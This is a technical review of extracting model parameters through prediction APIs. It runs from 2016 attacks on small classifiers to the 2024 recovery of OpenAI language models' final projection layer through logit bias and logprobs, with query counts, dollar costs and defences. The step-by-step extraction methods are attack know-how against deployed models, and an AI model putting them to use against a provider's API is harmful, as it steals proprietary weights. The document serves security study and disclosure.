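# The query and dollar cost of extracting parameters from deployed language models

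## How the cost is counted, and the first measurements on small models from 2016

Model extraction is the recovery of a machine-learning model, or a working copy of one, using only the inputs sent to it and the outputs it returns. The target usually runs on the servers of a company that charges customers for each request they send through an application programming interface (API). One request and its answer make one query. The customer never receives the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output for each input. There are a few dozen parameters in a small classifier and billions in a large language model.

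A model's answers reveal some information about its parameters, even when the parameters stay on a server, because every answer depends on them. Someone who knows the form of the mathematical function the model computes can turn each query's input and output into an equation whose only unknowns are the parameters. Whether anyone can solve these equations, and after how many queries, depends on the kind of model and how much detail the answers contain.

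*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measures the cost of extraction in two ways. Query cost is the number of requests an extraction needs. It determines how long the extraction takes, because providers limit how many requests a customer may send in a given period. Token cost is the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, sent and received. It determines the bill, because most providers charge by the token. Reducing one can increase the other, since an attacker may finish in fewer requests by putting more tokens in each.

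*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of successful extraction, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how well the copy performs the task, and fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, including on the target's mistakes. If the target labels a photograph of a cat "dog", a copy that answers "cat" gains accuracy and loses fidelity. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy and target agree on every possible input.

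### Prediction services in 2016

In 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller firm, BigML, offered services that trained a model on a customer's data and let the customer query it. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) noted that these services returned each predicted label with a confidence value, a probability given to many decimal places. For the simplest models, these values were enough to recover all the parameters.

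Logistic regression is the clearest case. The model multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). Inverting this formula gives the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, which is linear in the weights and b. Each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to find the weights and b, provided no equation follows from the others.

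For example, a model with two inputs might have w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The input (0, 0) removes the effect of both weights, so the model returns 0.622, which has log-odds of 0.5, the value of b. The input (1, 0) returns 0.924, or log-odds of 2.5, and subtracting b leaves the first weight, 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.378, or log-odds of −0.5, and subtracting b leaves the second weight, −1. Three queries therefore give all three parameters. Calculating from the rounded three-decimal answers would give 0.498, 2.000 and −0.996, so rounding reduces precision slightly but hardly protects the model.

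Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on a set of public data sets and extracted each with d + 1 queries, where d is the number of input features. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies matched the originals on every input tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so each extraction would have cost less than $0.10 there, though the team did not run the attack on Google. The number of queries does not depend on the amount of training data.

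The researchers ran the attack on Amazon and BigML against models they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. In every case below, the copy agreed with the original on all tested inputs.

| Service | Model type | Data set | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Circles | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
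| Amazon | Logistic regression | Iris | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 s | depends on the owner's fee |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 s | depends on the owner's fee |

The Digits figure equals the model's number of unknowns, which is 650 because each of the ten classes has 64 weights and a constant. Circles took 278 queries despite having only two inputs, because Amazon's service sorted numerical inputs into bins before applying the weights, and the team had to search for the edges of the bins. Most of the time in the table was spent waiting for the servers, at roughly a tenth of a second per query on Amazon and half a second on BigML.

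Decision trees needed a different approach because they have no equation to solve. A tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which can be identified by its label and confidence value. By changing one feature of the input at a time and checking whether the leaf changed, the team located every threshold in the German Credit tree with 1,722 queries. BigML also accepted queries with some features left blank, which allowed a search from the root downwards and cut the number to 1,150. BigML's minimum charge for 1,000 queries was between $0.10 and $5, depending on the subscription, so 1,150 queries would have cost between $0.12 and $5.75 before any higher fee from the model's owner.

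An obvious defence is to round the confidence values that the model returns. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on multiclass regressions, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than any attack using labels alone. For some classification trees, however, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack.

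Withholding the confidence values altogether had a much larger effect. An attacker who sees only the label has to search for the boundary at which it flips. For two-class linear models, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with confidence values. Multiclass regressions took 100 times as many, about 26,000 on average and 65,000 for Digits, to reach agreement above 99.9%. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, this raises the cost of extracting the Digits model from $0.07 to only $6.50.

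Small neural networks were harder to extract. Copying a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries that returned confidence values, and the copy agreed with the target on more than 99.9% of inputs. When queries returned only labels, extraction took an average of 108,200 queries per network and reached about 99% agreement on test data. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker would save any money with label-only extraction compared with paying for predictions legitimately.

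### Exact recovery of small neural networks

Those neural-network copies came from fitting, in which the attacker collects a model's answers and trains a new network to reproduce them. Jagielski and colleagues found that fitting does not produce an equivalent model. They trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on its own answers, and even with the same random starting weights and data order as the original, the copies agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images, because small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic led training to different weights. They therefore solved for the weights directly instead of training a copy.

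Their method works on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the network's output is made of linear pieces that meet at sharp bends. For a single unit with input weight 2, constant −1 and output weight 3, the output stays at zero until the input reaches 0.5, then rises with a slope of 6. Queries on either side reveal the bend and the slope, but not the weights, since a unit with input weight 1, constant −0.5 and output weight 6 produces exactly the same line. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the output unchanged. Every "exact" recovery in this field is therefore recovery up to symmetry, meaning that the attacker obtains one of a family of networks that give the same output for every input.

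Jagielski and colleagues find the bends by moving along a straight line through input space and looking for points where the slope of the output jumps. At each of these critical points, exactly one unit switches on or off. They then nudge each input coordinate in turn to measure the jump in slope along it, which equals the unit's weight on that coordinate times its output weight. Dividing one jump by another cancels the output weight and leaves the ratio of two input weights, which is as much as the symmetry allows them to recover. They use further queries to determine the signs, then recover the second layer with ordinary least squares.

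Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the idea to deeper networks. They treated extraction as similar to code-breaking, in which an analyst feeds chosen messages to a cipher to work out its key. Once they had recovered the first layer, they could compute its output for any input and attack the next layer as if it were the first. Small errors in one layer grow in the next, so much of the work went into precision. On a network with 100,480 parameters, they used about two and a half times as many queries as the earlier method and reduced the worst-case error in the output from about 34 to about 0.00000004.

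| Source | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues (fitted, not exact) | 1 | 2,225 | 11,125 | 5 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 12,500 | about 150,000 | 12 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | about 1.2 million | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 2 | 210 | about 66,000 | 312 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 3 | 1,110 | about 228,000 | 206 |
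| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 2 | 4,020 | about 371,000 | 92 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 | 100,480 | about 3 million | 30 |

In the exact recoveries, the researchers attacked networks on their own machines, so they paid no query fees. At Amazon's 2016 rate, three million predictions would have cost about $300.

For deeper networks the obstacle was computing time. The 2020 method recovers each unit's weights up to an unknown sign, and in the general case it has to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is 2^256 combinations for 256 units. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced this search with a test called the neuron wiggle. Starting from a critical point, they push the input in a direction that moves one chosen unit a lot and the others only a little, then push it the opposite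 way. The chosen unit's change reaches the output only on its active side, because the ReLU blocks it on the inactive side. A vote over 200 such points gives the sign. They tried this on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million parameters, and estimated that recovering all the signs would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer. The demonstration covered only the signs, and they rely on the 2020 technique for the rest of each weight.

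Their method still needed confidence values. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by a team that included Carlini and the cryptographer Adi Shamir, describes an attack that needs only the predicted labels. The team used it to extract nearly a million parameters from a network with 832 units in four hidden layers. They reported that both the number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

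Researchers dispute how far that claim holds. Jagielski and colleagues had already proved that some networks take exponentially many queries to extract, by constructing networks whose output is nonzero only in a tiny part of the input space. Polynomial methods therefore rely on the assumption that real networks are easier to extract. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) offers evidence that this assumption sometimes fails for trained networks. In networks trained on standard image sets, some units stay on for almost every input, and finding an input that switches them off can take a number of queries exponential in the depth. Missing those units also introduces errors into later layers. The same paper proposes a way around them. Complete recoveries from labels alone are still limited to small networks. The networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic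 Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) have four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, and the copies agree with the originals on over 98% of random inputs.

### Why these methods did not reach language models

The ReLU methods depend on changing an input by a tiny amount and measuring the effect. A language model takes tokens from a fixed list, so its input cannot be changed by less than a whole token. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed this as the first of five reasons the ReLU methods do not scale to commercial language models.

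Language models use activation functions other than the ReLU, and a smooth function has no bends for these attacks to find. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov called the ReLU the only assumption fundamental to their attack. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to a variant with an adjustable slope for negative inputs, but that function still has a sharp bend.

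Peeling assumes a plain stack of layers, each feeding only the next. Language models also contain attention, which combines information from different positions in the text; normalization steps, which rescale each vector; and residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it. The existing attacks could not handle any of these. Size adds to the difficulty. The 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an openly released language model from 2023, is some 50,000 times larger than the 1.25-million-parameter image classifier.

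Output precision is the last of the five. The exact methods of 2019 and 2020 assume outputs in 64-bit arithmetic, but commercial language models return much less precise ones. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledged that their exact attack fails if the provider adds noise to the probabilities, leaves some out or returns only the label. The 2024 attack that recovered a language model's last layer avoided most of these difficulties by starting at the output.

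### What a query count leaves out

Most of the figures so far are query counts. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers by training a substitute, and in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* they think query counts alone are a poor measure of cost. One problem is that papers use the same term for different quantities. Some report the number of queries an attack needed, while others report the most its designers allowed, and an attack may have stopped improving long before reaching that limit.

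A raw query count also does not reflect how hard the target was to extract. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest dividing it by the number of parameters, as in the table above, or by the size of the target's training set. Most of the attacks they reviewed used between 0.01 and 1 query per training sample, while attacks that had no real images and had to generate artificial ones used at least 100. For example, 50,000 queries amount to one per image for CIFAR-10, a common benchmark with 50,000 training images, but only about 0.04 per image for ImageNet, which has 1.3 million.

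The dollar cost is even harder to determine. Some papers on attacks against public APIs report the amount spent on queries, but Oliynyk and colleagues point out that these sums omit the cost of training the substitute model and of finding a suitable architecture and settings for it. For attacks that train a copy, the API bill is therefore a lower bound on the total cost. Exact recovery requires no training run, but it has computing costs of its own, as the sign problem showed.

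An attacker who can afford the queries may still be unable to send them. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed systems in which most models accepted no outside queries and some allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, but they note that a monitoring system can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries. Most of the experiments they reviewed used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

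## The 2024 recovery of the last layer of OpenAI models

The attack Carlini and colleagues published in 2024 targets the last layer of a transformer, the design behind most large language models. This layer is a single matrix multiplication, with no attention, normalization or activation function to complicate the attack.

A transformer turns a prompt into a vector of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies this vector by the projection matrix W, which has h columns and one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. This gives v logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The LLaMA models, for instance, have 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

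### How responses reveal the width

Suppose first that an API returned every logit, and that the model had only three tokens and a width of two. If the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the hidden vector (2, 3) gives the logits (2, 3, 5), and the hidden vector (−1, 4) gives (−1, 4, 3). The third logit is always the sum of the first two. Every later response the attacker receives is a weighted sum of these two responses.

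The attacker sends n prompts and places the responses side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. This matrix equals W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors for the n prompts. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Since W has h columns, the rank of Q cannot exceed h. With enough prompts it reaches h, unless the model leaves some direction of its hidden space unused. The attacker therefore keeps sending random prompts until the rank stops rising, and takes that rank as the model's width, h.

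Rounding errors distort this count because they make every response look slightly independent of the rest. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and gives the strength of each, called its singular value. Directions from the model have much larger singular values than directions from rounding, so when the values are sorted from largest to smallest, they drop sharply after the number of directions that equals the model's width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with each query until it reached 2,048.

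The team tested the method on six open models, where they could compare the result with the real weights.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in recovered W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

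GPT-2 Small is the only model whose width the attack clearly got wrong. The researchers collected the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 queries and found that, at its default precision, they spanned only 757 independent directions. At 64-bit precision they spanned all 768, but their components along about a dozen of these were very small. The attack measures the width a model effectively uses, which can be slightly smaller than the width its designers chose.

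### From the width to the matrix

The same responses also reveal W, but only multiplied by an unknown matrix. In the toy model, the first two responses side by side form a 3 × 2 matrix equal to W·G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (2, 3) and (−1, 4). The attacker sees this product but doesn't know W or G. Carlini and colleagues collect somewhat more than h responses and combine them using the singular value decomposition, which improves the precision, but they still obtain only W·G for an unknown invertible h × h matrix G.

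Further queries cannot determine G, because the logits would stay the same if a developer doubled every number in the hidden vectors and halved every entry of W. Other changes of basis also leave the logits unchanged if the developer adjusts the earlier layers to match. The normalization steps in real transformers rule out many of these changes. The team showed that an attacker could in principle narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which would halve the number of unknowns, but they have no efficient algorithm for doing so.

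Another possible route relies on companies often storing weights in only 4 or 8 bits. Only one choice of G would put every entry of W on such a coarse grid, but finding it is computationally hard in general.

The unknown part, G, is small compared with W. For ada, the smallest OpenAI model the team attacked, G has about 1 million entries and W about 51 million.

For the open models, the researchers computed the G that best aligned their extracted matrix with the real one and took the remaining difference as the error. A randomly initialized matrix would have an error of about 0.02, which is 33 times the largest error in the table.

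### Recovering logits through logit bias

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities (logprobs) of the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting, which developers use to steer or constrain a model's output, let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. An attacker could combine these two features to recover all the logits.

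The attacker first finds the most likely next token for a prompt to use as a reference. They then repeat the query with a large bias B on four other tokens, which puts them in the top five with the reference. Each logprob equals the token's logit, plus any bias, minus a normalizing term shared by all tokens in the response. Subtracting the reference's logprob from a boosted token's logprob cancels that term. Subtracting B as well leaves the difference between the two original logits.

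For example, suppose B is 20, the boosted token has a logprob of −0.5, and the reference token has a logprob of −12. The gap is 11.5, so the boosted token's original logit was 8.5 below the reference's. Probabilities determine only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Each query yields four logits, so the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time. The team also devised a method to extract five logits per query, but it was numerically unstable. In practice it needed 0.64 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the four-logit method, and recovered half as many bits of precision.

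These figures can be used to check the reported query counts. Ada has a width of 1,024. According to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), GPT-3 models use GPT-2's token encoding, which has 50,257 tokens. Recovering every logit for 1,024 prompts therefore takes 1,024 × 50,257 ÷ 4 queries, or about 12.9 million. Carlini and colleagues report fewer than 20 million, which leaves room for extra prompts. The attack uses about a quarter of a query per entry of W, whereas the exact attacks on small ReLU networks needed 12 to 312 queries per parameter.

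Finding only the width takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of just over h tokens for each prompt rather than the whole vocabulary. For ada, this takes roughly 260,000 queries, well below the reported bound of 2 million.

The simplest query uses two tokens, one sent and one received. The team reduced this by putting a very large bias on one token, so that the model kept repeating it, and a smaller bias on four others, so that they stayed in the top five. Each repetition lengthens the text, which makes it a new prompt and reveals four more logits. Ten repetitions yield 40 logits from 11 tokens, while ten separate queries would use 20 tokens.

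### What the extraction cost

The team attacked five OpenAI models available on January 1, 2024. Ada and babbage were small models from the GPT-3 family, and babbage-002 was their designated replacement. The other two were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family that ChatGPT then used. OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Queries for width | Cost of width | Queries for W | Cost of W | Was W extracted? |
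|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | under 20 million | $4 | Yes |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million | $12 | Yes |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | under 4 million (as printed) | $12 | No, estimate |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | under 400 million | $2,000 | No, estimate |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | under 400 million | $8,000 | No, estimate |

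The often-quoted price of "under $20" covers ada and babbage together, at $16. The team extracted the matrices of only these two models, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after alignment. According to the notes to the paper's price table, the researchers did not run the full attack on the other three models, to keep those weights secure, though one sentence in the paper suggests that it worked on all five. Their figures for these three are projections from each model's size.

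Both extracted models were also at the end of their service. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI had scheduled requests for its original GPT-3 models to switch to newer ones on January 4, 2024.

In the abstract, Carlini and colleagues also estimate that recovering the whole projection matrix of "gpt-3.5-turbo" would cost under $2,000 in queries. That figure fits only the instruct version. Their estimate for the chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, is four times as high, with the same bound on the number of queries.

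Overhead tokens probably account for most of this difference. The chat API adds billed tokens to every message to mark who is speaking and where the reply begins. Carlini and colleagues measured seven overhead tokens per query on gpt-3.5-turbo. This matches OpenAI's token guide, which lists three for each message, one for the speaker's role and three to start the reply. A two-token query therefore becomes nine tokens, 4.5 times as long, and returns the same four logits. Repetition reduces the effect because the overhead is added once per request. Ten repetitions in the chat API use 18 tokens, compared with 90 for ten separate queries.

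The printed query count for babbage-002's matrix looks ten times too low. It equals the bound for finding the width alone, while for each of the other models the matrix bound is ten times the width bound. The vocabulary size also suggests that the count is too low. In *Tokenizers for davinci-002 and babbage-002*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user compared the token counts billed by the API with those of several encodings and found that babbage-002 matched the encoding with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. With that vocabulary and a width of 1,536, full extraction would take about 38 million queries at four logits per query.

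Repetition could in principle reduce the number of requests to 4 million, but the bounds for ada and babbage match the count without that saving. The price is also more consistent with the higher number. OpenAI's product page for babbage-002 lists $0.40 per million tokens. At that rate, 4 million two-token queries would cost about $3, while 38 million tokens, the minimum needed to reveal all the logits at four per token, would cost about $15. The estimate of $12 is much closer to $15, so "4 million" is probably a misprint for 40 million.

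### A second estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, discovered the same weakness independently. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 responses from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a later version of the chat model, between February 1 and 19, 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers thought this range overestimated the model's width, which they guessed was 4,096.

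Two arguments support an estimate of 4,096 for the model's width. Designers usually choose a power of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the measured range. Errors in the data can also only add directions, so about 500 corrupted responses would make a model of width 4,096 look like one of width 4,600. The first argument is fairly weak, because the width of babbage-002 is 1,536 and two of the four LLaMA widths are not powers of two either. OpenAI confirmed the width that Carlini and colleagues found for its GPT-3.5 models but asked them not to publish it, so 4,096 remains an informed guess.

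Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the price of recovering the model's image, their term for the set of all outputs W can produce. Knowing the image amounts to knowing W up to the unknown matrix G. Their estimates assume a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an API that returns five logprobs.

| Method | Logits per query | Queries per full response | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
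| Fastest, but numerically unstable | 5 | 20,000 | $410 |
| Numerically stable | 4 | 25,000 | $512 |
| Adapted to an API with varying answers | 3 | 133,000 | $2,724 |

The last row reflects a complication in OpenAI's API, which did not always give the same answer to the same query. The researchers suggest that several copies of the model were running on different hardware, each with slightly different outputs. To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between their logprobs as a fingerprint. This uses up two of the five logprobs, and with four copies the attacker needs about four times as many queries to collect a complete response from any one of them.

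The numerically stable method is essentially the one Carlini and colleagues used, but it costs $512, about a sixteenth of their $8,000 estimate for the chat model. Part of the gap comes from a price cut that OpenAI announced on January 25, 2024 in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5*, the price of input tokens fell by half, to $0.50 per million, and the price of output tokens fell by a quarter, to $1.50 per million.

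All three estimates in the table equal $5 per million queries, which at those rates pays for seven input tokens and one output token per query. At the old rates, the $512 figure would have been about $920. The rest of the gap must come from the assumed numbers of queries and tokens, which outsiders cannot reconstruct for the $8,000 figure while the width remains secret.

Finlayson and colleagues estimate that once an attacker has the image, each further full response takes about 800 queries, down from 20,000. Any new response is a weighted sum of the ones already collected, so about 4,096 of its logits determine all 100,000.

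### Permission and disclosure

Carlini and colleagues first thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial language model APIs. By their own account, they built a working version in November and notified every vulnerable service they knew of in December. They also told several providers whose APIs were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. After a standard 90-day waiting period, Google changed its API, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the team then published.

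The attack also applied to Google's PaLM-2, but all five models in the price table belong to OpenAI because these were the only production models the researchers had advance permission to attack. OpenAI, where one of the researchers worked, gave that permission and helped check the results. The researchers then deleted all data associated with the attack.

The researchers later worked out that they could use the same responses to tell which of two common normalization methods a model uses, because one of them removes a direction from the hidden space. They found the missing direction in the logprobs from ada and babbage, but they could not run this test on the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted the logprobs from those models.

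### How much of a model one layer is

The projection matrix W is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 131 million, or 2% of the parameters. In LLaMA 65B it has twice as many entries but makes up only 0.4% of the parameters, because the rest of the model grows much faster. Scaling up the dollar prices for W by parameter count would not give the price of a whole model. The remaining layers are nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack even to the second-to-last one.

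"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes the attack as an existence proof and the first theft of precise information about a deployed transformer. The paper identifies no immediate practical consequences of knowing this layer. The layer is mainly useful for revealing the model's width, which often correlates with its total size. The paper suggests that the layer might help with other attacks, and leaves open whether this kind of extraction threatens developers more than distillation, which copies a model's behaviour by training on its outputs.

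Finlayson and colleagues also use the width to estimate the model's size. They think GPT-3.5 Turbo probably uses around 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have about that many. The total could be much higher if the model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active at a time.

Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a vulnerability and propose defences, but Finlayson and colleagues think its benefits outweigh the harm and would leave the APIs as they were. They argue that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model. Each version of a model has its own image, the subspace in which its outputs lie. In tests on Pythia-70M, Finlayson and colleagues used this to match an output to the exact training checkpoint that produced it. A customer could use the same check to detect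 an unannounced change to a model.

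## The price after the API changes, and the cost of going further, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 attack on the last layer depended on combining logprobs with logit bias, and Google and OpenAI responded by restricting that combination. According to Carlini and colleagues, the restriction makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

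OpenAI made its change on March 3, 2024. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reported that logit bias still affected which tokens the model produced but no longer changed the returned logprobs. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about March 4 and noted that the API could now list the 20 most likely tokens instead of five. The longer list is of little use for this attack because customers can no longer choose which tokens appear on it.

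Access to logprobs has since become rarer. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a handful of models. Access may be wider than that, since Zhang, Rando and colleagues also used logprobs from Google's Gemini 2.0 in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. They found that 20 logprobs from a single call reveal the number format in which a model computes its logits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a 16-bit one.

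OpenAI's API reference still includes a field for the logprobs of the most likely tokens. According to its *Create chat completion* page, which lists models up to GPT-6 Astra, support for individual settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. The page also lists shutdown dates of September 28 and October 23, 2026 for the chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the 2024 papers priced, so those prices are now historical.

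### The price without logprobs

When an API accepts logit bias but returns no usable logprobs, each response reveals only which token scored highest. An attacker can still work out the logits from many such responses. Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries this takes and how precise the results are.

| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | 0.25 | 23.0 |
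| Top logprob only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Token only, simplest method | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Token only, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without logprobs, the attack needs about 15 times as many queries, 3.7 per logit instead of 0.25. The team used only the version with logprobs on OpenAI's models because any other would have cost much more.

They also calculated how much further the 3.7 queries per logit could fall. With OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens per query, each answer has about 300 possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ 300, or 8.2, bits. Locating a logit within a range of 100 to a precision of ε takes log₂(100/ε) bits, so each logit needs at least about 0.81 + 0.12 log₂(1/ε) queries. That is 1.53 queries for 6 bits of precision and 3.57 for 23 bits. At the 18 bits their best method achieved, the minimum is about 3.0, which leaves little room for improvement.

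The bound assumes that logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. Real logits probably cluster around a typical value, which would make them easier to guess and reduce the minimum. Carlini and colleagues left attacks that exploit this clustering to future work.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's image would cost $16,384 without logprobs, and $512 with logprobs and the numerically stable method. The higher figure is based on 800,000 queries per full response, or eight for each of 100,000 tokens. Eight is the base-10 logarithm of 100 million, the ratio of the range to the precision they assumed. However, the method they priced is a binary search, which halves the range with each query, so it would need about 27 queries per token and cost about $54,000 at the same price per query. Carlini and colleagues' best method would cost about $7,600,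 though with less precision.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. At 3.7 queries per logit, extraction from a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 1.5 billion queries, or 17 days at 1,000 queries a second. With logprobs, it takes 102 million queries and a little over a day.

An attacker pays much of this cost only once, because anyone who has the image can recover later responses far more cheaply, with or without logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the first attacker could publish the image for others to reuse, so they doubt that a provider can rely on the attack's inefficiency for protection.

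### Other defences and what they cost users

The two 2024 papers discuss several other defences, most of which make the API less useful or the model more expensive.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops all known methods of recovering full outputs | Developers lose a way to steer and constrain output |
| Offer a list of banned tokens instead | Hides the logits | Developers can forbid a token but not make it more or less likely |
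| Add noise to the logits | Makes the recovered W less accurate | Outputs become less useful |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | Keeps the attacker from collecting h logits for one prompt | The provider must track queries across all accounts, which creates privacy risks |
| Disguise the width | Makes the model look wider than it is | Almost no effect on outputs |
| Add a nonlinear step to the last layer | Removes the pattern that reveals the width | The final layer becomes much larger, and the provider has to train a new model |

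Query limits are also hard to set because a limit that depended on the model's real width would reveal that width. Carlini and colleagues also considered detecting suspicious query patterns, but attackers have often evaded such systems.

A provider can disguise the width by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random numbers, keeping their effect too small to change the model's predictions noticeably. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. The attacker still recovers the real directions, mixed with the false ones, so this defense hides the model's size better than it hides W.

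Adding noise to the logits has the opposite weakness, because it makes the recovered matrix less accurate but does not hide the model's width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added increasing amounts of noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, from 0.000003 to 0.036, but the attack found the correct width every time, even when the noise was as large as the logits. Storing weights at low precision also adds a kind of noise, but when Carlini and colleagues compressed LLaMA 7B to 8 and then 4 bits per weight, they recovered its width with the same number of queries.

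### Narrowing the unknown to a rotation

The last-layer attack recovers W multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix G. Nearly all current language models have a normalization step just before the last layer, and an attacker who collects far more outputs can use it to narrow G down to a rotation.

Normalization gives every hidden vector the same length, so all of them lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and every output of the model lies on its surface. Suppose a model has a width of two, its hidden vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, and W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The outputs then lie on an ellipse 6 units wide and 2 high. An attacker who fits an ellipse to the outputs learns the stretching factors, 3 and 1, and their directions. The attacker cannot learn whether the circle was rotated before it was stretched, because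 the rotation would not change the ellipse.

Five points determine an ellipse, because its equation has five coefficients. In h dimensions the equation has h(h + 3)/2 coefficients, and the attacker needs at least that many outputs. For a width of 4,096, that is 8,394,752 outputs, about 2,000 times the 4,096 that reveal W up to G.

In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated what these outputs would cost at OpenAI's September 16 prices. The last column below gives the 2024 estimates for W alone, at early 2024 prices.

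| Model | Assumed width | Outputs needed | Price of the ellipsoid | Price of W alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
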